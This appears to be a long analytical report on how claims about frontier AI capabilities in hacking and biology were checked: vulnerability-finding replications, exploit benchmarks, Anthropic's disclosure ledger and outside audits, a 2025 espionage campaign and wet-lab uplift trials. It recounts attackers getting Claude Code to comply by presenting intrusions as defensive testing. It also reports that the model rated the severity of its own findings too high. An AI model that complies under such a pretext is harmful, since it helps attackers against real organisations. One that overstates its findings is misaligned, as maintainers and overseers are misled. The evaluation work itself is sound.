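clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* soon put Aisle's claim to the test. A security researcher who sells training courses ran the scanner with two open models on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. Both models missed the flaw at first, and Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a length check. But when the researcher repeated the scan of the relevant file, Gemma found the flaw in 17 of 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20b's review stage kept it in 11 of 14. Had the researcher stopped after the first run, the result would have been reported as a failed replication. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) measured this variation on another program and found that an average run recovered only about 68% to 91% of the flaws that two runs found between them.

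Repeating the scan did not remove the false alarms. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings that the scanner marked as valid, but only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the target. That rate of about 3% is much better than the 0.15% in the calculation above, but it comes after three rounds of filtering. The researcher then had the model check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, which cut the 30 findings to five. In a separate test, this new filter kept the FreeBSD flaw in all five trials.

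In June, Fort replied to the critics with evidence from Aisle's full commercial system. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports new flaws in FreeBSD, OpenSSL and curl that the projects' maintainers confirmed, including some that Aisle found in FreeBSD after the flaws Anthropic had showcased there were fixed. This is much stronger evidence than the April test, because nobody had given Aisle the answers. It undermines the idea that finding serious unknown flaws requires Mythos Preview. But it comes from a large system and the experts who built it, so it does not show that the small models from April could do the same alone.

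It also does not show that the two systems perform equally well for the same effort. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Discoveries rose sharply after its release, but Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The repaired-code control would be a good way to test this, but Anthropic had published no false-alarm rate for comparison, as Schneier on Security had complained.

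### From a flaw to a working attack

Aisle's first test, including its repaired-code control, and Semgrep's single-function runs tested only whether a model could recognise a flaw. The tests by Vidoc and the rediscovery paper, and Semgrep's whole-file runs, came closer to testing whether a model could find flaws unaided, but the testers still chose the file. In Aisle's kernel scan and later discoveries, a system did find flaws unaided, and people checked the results. None of these tests covered the remaining part of Anthropic's claim, that the model could turn flaws into working attacks. Aisle had asked its models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which protections were absent. The models sketched plausible attacks, but nobody ran them.

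For working attacks, the better evidence comes from giving many models the same known flaws and checking their exploits automatically. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them well enough to run any code it chose. No other model did this for any of the flaws with the same scaffold, though one did it for two with a private scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's academic developers checked the results and transcripts. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

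Public models could already write easier exploits. Forescout, a security company, found that half of the models it tested could write working exploits on their own, including the open model Kimi K2.5. Mythos Preview stood out that spring because it succeeded on hard targets. Its results on those targets supported Anthropic's claim of a large advance, while critics of the claim had mostly tested something else.

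### The GPT-4 result of 2024

A similar argument had taken place two years earlier. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois tested ten models on 15 publicly known flaws, 14 of them with a CVE. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions, and the other nine models exploited none. They presented this as evidence that AI agents could hack real systems and not only practice exercises.

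With the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%, which gives a Wilson interval of about 62% to 96%. A flaw counted as exploited if GPT-4 succeeded at least once in five attempts; the success rate over all attempts was 40%. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw, or 7%, although it correctly identified five. The paper itself therefore showed that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting a flaw someone had described than at finding one.

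Chris Rohlf pointed out in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the agent could search the web. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and linked from the official vulnerability database. GPT-4 might have looked up these exploits and adapted them. Fang and colleagues had noted that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, which rules out memorisation but not a web search.

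Rohlf did not prove that GPT-4 had copied the exploits. Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompt for ethical reasons, offering it on request, and Rohlf complained that without the code or the model's outputs nobody could check how GPT-4 had succeeded. He also tested GPT-4 without web access, giving it the description of one flaw, and it failed to exploit the flaw because the description lacked a necessary detail. That single failure is weak evidence about the other fourteen flaws. Rohlf did show that the experiment could not distinguish writing an exploit from retrieving one, so the wider claim was unproved.

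Within two months, the same group returned to the problem of finding vulnerabilities. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) reported that teams of agents, this time given no descriptions, did up to 4.3 times better than earlier agents on 14 real flaws. Much of the weakness in the earlier result had come from the scaffold.

By 2026, newer models were producing different results, in tests with better controls. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and no internet access. The models had to work out each flaw from the change in the code, and an exploit counted only if it worked on the old version and failed on the fixed one. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits and Claude Opus 4.8 produced two. These results come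 from the company that sells the models, and the targets were copies of the engine running outside the full browser, which has further defences. But the models could not have looked up an exploit during the test, so Rohlf's main objection does not apply. On 21 Windows flaws, also without internet access, Mythos Preview built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

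## Checking cyber claims against public records

Public records offer a way to check Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, which neither AISI's practice networks nor the experiments with smaller models tested. When someone reports a real flaw in open-source software, the maintainer usually releases a patch and often publishes a CVE, and outsiders can count these without access to the model. Attacks on real organisations leave records too, such as the victims' logs and the breach reports they file with regulators.

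### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Since May, Anthropic (2026) has published a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates, which are all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws the models had produced, counted before anyone checked them. The total covers several Claude models, so it does not show how many Mythos Preview found. It also excludes anything that partners such as Microsoft found in their own products.

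Some candidates go to one of six security firms engaged by Anthropic. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers after this review and another 3,225 without it, in some cases because maintainers had asked to see everything. These 5,087 reports went to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of them and patched 629 of the flaws.

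In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were checking every report by hand before it went out. By November, 63% of reports had gone out without that check. Anthropic explained in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

The 94.2% applies only to the candidates the firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic still prioritizes the candidates that look most severe, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The total also contains repeats. Of the 7,349 findings Anthropic had reported or planned to report, it had marked 1,654 (more than a fifth) as duplicates of its other findings.

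The original claim was about flaws of high or critical severity, and the evidence for that is thinner. In its May update, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from the six firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 valid (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Applying the second rate to all 6,202 gives

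6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870,

which matches the company's own estimate of nearly 3,900. The word "thousands" therefore depended on extrapolation, because reviewers had confirmed only about 1,100 severe flaws by then.

The May figures also undercut the extrapolation Anthropic made in April, when contractors had agreed exactly with 89% of the model's severity ratings. In May, reviewers kept only 69% of the valid findings at high or critical, even though this test was easier to pass because a flaw downgraded from critical to high still counted.

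Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of valid findings, but patches lag behind findings. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list for security researchers, preserves the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November the share had risen to 12%, even though reports had more than tripled. The November patches amount to only 1.7% of all 37,966 candidates, but most of those candidates had not yet reached anyone who could fix them.

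### What a hash can prove

For flaws it cannot yet describe publicly, Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes, the document fingerprints it first used in April. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company writes a document for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The document, m, gives the project, the version and location of the faulty code, a technical description, the steps to reproduce the problem and the severity ratings so far. Anthropic then publishes

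c = SHA3-512(m),

where SHA3-512 is a standard public function that turns any document into a string of 512 bits. When the waiting period ends, Anthropic releases m, and anyone can apply the same function and compare the result with c. Changing a single character of m would give a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second document with the same hash. Anthropic therefore can't publish the hash of a vague suspicion in May and present a more impressive flaw in November as the document behind it. Nor can it raise the original severity rating without anyone noticing.

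A matching hash is no evidence that the flaw is real, because a mistaken report can be hashed too. The "date committed" also doesn't prove that the hash existed on that date. It comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. To prove that a hash existed by a certain day, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved on or before that day.

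Hashes also don't prevent selective reporting. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, so about 30,000 candidates had no entry. Anthropic had withdrawn 419 entries. If it withdraws one before revealing the flaw, outsiders see only the hash and the date, and cannot tell whether the finding was wrong. Some withdrawals are harmless, since editing a finding's details creates a new hash and a new entry.

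### VulnCheck's four audits

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, began auditing the programme in April. Its researcher Patrick Garrity searched the CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Thirty-five described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products connected to them. The other 40 credited researchers at Anthropic or working with it, and 28 of those described flaws in Firefox. Only one record, for the FreeBSD flaw, was explicitly tied to Project Glasswing.

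That was a fair description of the public evidence but a weak test of the claim. Only about a week had passed since the announcement, and Anthropic had said that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. The public record in mid-April would therefore have looked much the same whether the claim was true or false.

Later audits had more evidence to draw on. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that the FreeBSD flaw was missing from the new ledger and that ten findings remained unpublished past Anthropic's own 90-day deadline. Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw, which appears on the dashboard's November list.

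Other gaps remained. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's lists with one another and found that they disagreed. The list of CVEs had 70 entries, for example, while the main ledger had 82. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them. The largest mismatch was in the number of fixes:

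| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed findings judged valid | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the bottom row and concluded that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes in two months. The row above it shows 208 more. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site that runs its own small AI vulnerability scanner, noted that the two November figures differed. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" as a patch that landed after the company sent its report, but has no entry for "fixed", so it does not explain the gap. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference until Anthropic names the projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's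 Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, still used the lower figure, reporting 217 fixes as less than 0.5% of all findings. The correct share is 0.57%, and the total again includes tens of thousands of candidates that no maintainer had seen.

VulnCheck also misread the jump in duplicates from two to more than 1,600. Garrity took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. The jump is therefore evidence that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice, which is partly why it lowered three of its totals in November.

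VulnCheck was right to question the rise in the share of valid findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August figures as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid. Between August and November, then, the firms reviewed 1,368 more findings, but the number of valid ones rose by 1,433. Even if every newly reviewed finding had been valid, the rate would have reached only

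(4,576 + 1,368) / 6,376 ≈ 93.2%.

The figure rose to 94.2% because either the firms changed some earlier verdicts or Anthropic removed some rejected findings from the count. There may be a good reason for this, but greater model accuracy alone does not explain the rise.

The most useful result of the audits is that Claude overrated severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually give a rating by publishing a security advisory, so the comparison leaves out most reports that they rejected or had not yet handled. Maintainers also use different scales. But the firms in the May review, which had different incentives from the maintainers, also confirmed far fewer severe flaws than Claude had reported.

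By November, Garrity had counted 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, using credits, advisories and Linux kernel changes as well as the ledger. That is nearly twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck called the total underwhelming because it was about 0.5% of the CVEs published in 2026. But CVEs are a poor unit for this comparison, because one CVE can cover a single flaw or more than a hundred.

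### Firefox and curl

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is the clearest example of both the model's success and the problem with counting CVEs. Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had identified, but these bugs did not receive 271 separate CVEs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company groups bugs found by its own staff and tools, and that three CVEs in that release covered 316 such bugs, including some found by methods other than Mythos Preview.

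Mozilla, which maintains the code, rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low, and published a dozen of the underlying reports. It rates a bug high when the bug causes certain kinds of memory error that normal browsing could trigger. It generally does not build an exploit to check, so a high rating does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser. In most cases an attacker would need to combine several such bugs to get past Firefox's other defences.

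The model worked within a scaffold built by Mozilla's engineers, which asked it to write and run a test case for each suspected bug and so filtered out those that could not be reproduced. The engineers had already found serious bugs with the same scaffold and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic points out that Mozilla fixed over ten times as many bugs in Firefox 150 as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148, but Mozilla changed its methods as well as the model between those releases, improving them along the way. The Firefox 150 results are good evidence that Mythos Preview can find hundreds of real security bugs in well-tested software with expert support, but weaker evidence of how much better it is than its predecessor.

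The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool installed on billions of devices, had a very different experience. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that someone with access to the model ran for the project in May. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false positives about behaviour that curl already documents, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

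Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was notably better than earlier AI tools. But an improvement was unusually hard to show on curl, because those tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months and most of the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg made the same point and added that the model might do better on other software.

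In the autumn, curl joined Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), a free service that sends maintainers reports no human has reviewed. On 5 November the project received 45 reports of vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's initial verdicts:

- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- three were not bugs at all;
- one was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

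The curl reports don't test the dashboard's 94.2%, because the dashboard's figures stop at 2 November, three days before curl received the reports, and cover only findings that a firm had reviewed. VulnCheck had cited an interim count of the curl reports as a reason to doubt the 94.2%, when 34 had been published and nine of those still awaited a verdict. The batch also doesn't test whether Claude overrates severity, because Anthropic had described 44 of the 45 reports as low severity and one as medium. The batch's main fault was that many of the reports described ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

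### How 94%, 20% and 11% can all be correct

Each percentage answers a different question:

| Result | Which findings | What counted | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 6,376 reviewed findings from many projects | A real flaw, even if already known or unlikely to be fixed | Firms engaged by Anthropic |
| 20% | Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl | A vulnerability by curl's standards | curl's security team |
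| 11% | 45 unreviewed reports about curl | A vulnerability, after curl had raised its standards | curl's maintainers |

The definition of a vulnerability matters most. If a program crashes when another program uses it in a way the manual forbids, the fault may be real and easy to reproduce, but the maintainer may reasonably say that it doesn't help an attacker. Anthropic's figure includes real flaws outside a project's "threat model", the set of attacks its maintainers try to prevent. The company says it has to rely on the firms' verdicts because maintainers have not yet given theirs.

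The success rate for the November batch depends heavily on what counts as a true positive. Stenberg's team found a genuine problem in 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, but 36 of those were ordinary bugs and only five, or 11% of the batch, were vulnerabilities. The 91% is close to the dashboard's rate, though this may be a coincidence, since nobody knows how many of the 36 ordinary bugs the firms would have counted as valid. But a maintainer who takes "94% true positives" to mean 94 vulnerabilities in every hundred reports will be badly disappointed, even if Anthropic has counted correctly.

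The projects and the standards also differed. curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs of its kind, and by November its team had decided to stop treating very unlikely problems as vulnerabilities. About 43% of all the reports the team received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. The 20% figure is imprecise in any case, because one success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 62%.

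None of the three percentages estimates how many of the 37,966 candidates are vulnerabilities that their maintainers would accept. Maintainers from many projects would have to judge a random sample to establish that. The April claim partly held up. Paid reviewers have confirmed thousands of real flaws, and the fixes to Firefox and other projects show that many of them mattered. The claim that thousands were severe extrapolates from the model's own ratings, which both reviewers and maintainers have found too high.

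### The espionage campaign of 2025

Claims about attacks are harder to check because an attack doesn't have to result in a patch or CVE. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. According to the company, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people intervened at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got the model to comply by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic had a commercial interest, since it sells the same models to defenders and argued that the attack showed why defenders need them.

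The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as internet addresses and file fingerprints) that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Anthropic did not name the victims either. Without such details, companies that suspected they had been targeted could not check, and other researchers could not compare the campaign with known attacks. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which at first said that the model had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said thousands of requests, often several per second.

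The report's simplest claim is that attackers used Claude to break into real organisations. Anthropic was in a good position to know this because its own servers had handled the requests. Its account also included details that made the model look less impressive, such as login credentials that were listed as obtained in the model's output but did not work.

The figure of 80% to 90% is much harder to interpret. A model that sends a thousand routine requests while a person makes five decisions has done more than 99% of the actions, but the person may have supplied everything that made the attack succeed. Outsiders could not test this figure, or the claim that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, on the evidence released. They would need the logs and a definition of "work" for the first, and intelligence that Anthropic did not publish for the second.

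Later evidence makes the campaign more plausible but does not confirm Anthropic's account of it. AISI's range tests of a newer Claude model show that largely automated attacks on weakly defended networks are possible, but they do not show what an older model did to thirty real organisations the year before.

### A withdrawn figure for ransomware

In a 2025 working paper, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and employees of Safe Security, a company that sells tools for managing cyber risk, made a much broader claim on much weaker evidence. They examined about 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, and attributed roughly 80% of them to attackers using AI.

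Beaumont and other security researchers criticized the paper that autumn. It described nearly every major ransomware group as using AI but gave no evidence that would let readers check individual cases. It also included Emotet, a family of malicious software that first appeared in 2014, years before today's language models. MIT then took the paper off its website and said the authors were revising it.

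Measuring the share of ransomware attacks that use AI requires a definition that someone can apply to each attack. A gang that has a chatbot correct the spelling in a ransom note and a gang that lets a model run the whole intrusion both use AI, but with very different consequences. The measurement also requires evidence from each attack, such as recovered logs or the model provider's records, because the damaged files rarely show who or what wrote the code. The paper's withdrawal removed the support for the 80% figure but did not establish the true share.

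The two claims attracted similar scepticism but deserve different treatment. Anthropic had direct evidence of one campaign but published too little of it. The ransomware paper made a claim about thousands of attacks without showing direct evidence for them.

### Incident data from autumn 2026

A year later, government agencies were reporting more attacks that involved AI. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had described "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

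According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose at least sevenfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access. One attack on a shared supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports, so breach reports may rise faster than attacks.

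The FBI warned on 5 December, according to Newsweek, that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. These agencies don't sell AI models, and they receive information from many victims, so their accounts are better evidence of a general trend than either of the 2025 claims. But none of the three estimated a share of attacks that could replace the withdrawn 80%. The British account fits part of what Anthropic described in 2025, since the attackers in that campaign also relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools.

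Clubic reported in November that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, and that VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number exploited roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

VulnCheck's November audit found an even lower share among flaws credited to Anthropic, with two of 442 (0.45%) exploited. At the general rate of 1.4%, about six would have been exploited, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty. VulnCheck took the low number as evidence that the model's discoveries were not dangerous, but the number would also be low if the programme had succeeded in its purpose of getting flaws fixed before attackers could use them.

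## Randomised trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

Biology has no equivalent of the patches, CVEs and breach reports that outsiders can count after hacking, and nobody wants to wait for an attack to find out how much a model helps an attacker. Researchers can instead watch people attempt harmless versions of the work, some with AI and some without. The early headline claims lacked that comparison.

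In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. But the exercise had no control group using a search engine instead, and nobody checked whether a beginner could have followed the advice.

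A more precise claim came in 2025 from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped build the test.

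### From test scores to trials

The 94% figure compares a model with experts, whereas uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model and the internet) − P(success with the internet alone)

We can't get either probability from a test score. Experts wrote the questions, so each one already contains the relevant details in the right vocabulary. A beginner looking at a dish of dying cells has to notice which details matter, describe them to the AI, judge whether its advice is any good and then carry it out by hand.

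A randomised trial estimates both probabilities directly. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups are alike on average in skill, motivation and traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would readily produce, the model is the likely cause. Researchers usually also register the main outcome in advance, which stops them from picking the most striking result afterwards.

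Two trials in 2024 applied this method to planning on paper. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two AI models. Compared with the internet-only group, users of one model scored slightly better and users of the other slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants worked in teams of three, which left only about a dozen plans to compare, and the models sometimes refused to help. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, a model it sells. To limit refusals, it used a research version with weaker safeguards. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy than those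 without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Trials in a *wet lab*, where people handle physical biological material, began on a very small scale. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. If each group had five people, even five successes in one group and two in the other would not have been significant.

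### Active Site's trial

The largest published wet-lab trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 chosen at random had AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body supported by AI companies, paid for part of the work and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

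The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone towards five goals: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three are the core of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was success at all three. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off, so refusals are unlikely to explain a weak result.

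Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who judged their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before anyone assessed them. The researchers made one change after the trial ended, lowering the pass mark for virus production fivefold. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one side.

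Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The results for single tasks mostly leaned the other way, as Active Site sets out in its own summary:

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

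The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. But having AI may have affected who kept coming, so random assignment gives less assurance that the groups in that comparison were alike. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If a tool were useless, four independent tests of it would still produce at least one "significant" result about 19% of the time.

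Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. In a statistical model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. So AI probably helped people to get started and get further, but its effect on finishing remained unclear.

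### What 153 people could show

Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer people in both groups succeeded than assumed, which made the trial much less sensitive than planned.

The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, n, shows how much less. It uses the true success rates without AI (p₁) and with it (p₂), and their average (p̄):

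n = (1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm in a test for improvement only, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p₁ at 6.6% and p₂ at 20%, n is about 78 people per group. The trial had roughly 77 per group, so it could reliably detect an effect only if AI tripled the completion rate to about 20%. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated that they had a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% and a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%.

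The internet group had five completions and the AI group had four. The AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%, and about 1,300 in each to detect a 1.4-fold rise.

The main result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting completions by three quarters to multiplying them by 2.6. To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no effect, and they designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate is good evidence that AI did not make novices five or ten times as successful in mid-2025, but it leaves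 open whether AI helped them modestly.

The trial gives better evidence of how many novices succeed with AI than of how much AI helps them. Four completions out of 77 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%. That is low enough to show that a typical undergraduate with a 2025 chatbot could not do this work in eight weeks, regardless of how the internet group did.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

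Many people attributed the result to *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. Some evidence from the trial fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model or other resource, perhaps because videos show how to do things by hand. The AI group's confidence in the models fell during the trial, while the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them.

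The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, offered a different explanation based on the chat logs and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which is a computational problem. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group passed this step but only 12 of them succeeded at the task, which suggested that the lab work was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones.

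By the new count, 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of them also used a suitable method. Of those 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% under the old count. Wrong advice from the models apparently contributed to many of the failures.

The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because the people who found the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. Even if it applied to all 60 people who had requested materials, perfect advice would have led to about 25 of them assembling the DNA, twice the actual number. Completing the core tasks also required producing the virus, which only 18% of the AI group did, so better advice on DNA alone could not have raised the main result above 18%. That is about the lowest rate at which the trial could have detected an effect.

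Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it is weaker evidence than a new trial would be, because people can misunderstand or ignore good advice.

### Large effects on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more alarming headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. The work came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. Participants answered questions or wrote code for eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

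The 4.16 is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of accuracies exaggerates the change. The internet group was right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, or about three and a half times the internet group's. This is still a large effect, and the 95% range for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

Zhang and colleagues used a weaker design than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, while 47 people with a science background each did a coding task either with or without AI. Alternating allowed each person's results with AI to be compared with their results without it, but ten people is a small sample for a claim about novices. A few participants also found some of the published test questions online. On the Virology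 Capabilities Test, accuracy was 28% with AI and 5% without. On one long virology task, the group without AI did slightly better, possibly because all participants had been given the scientific paper they most needed.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 22%. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices may have done better partly because they had more time.

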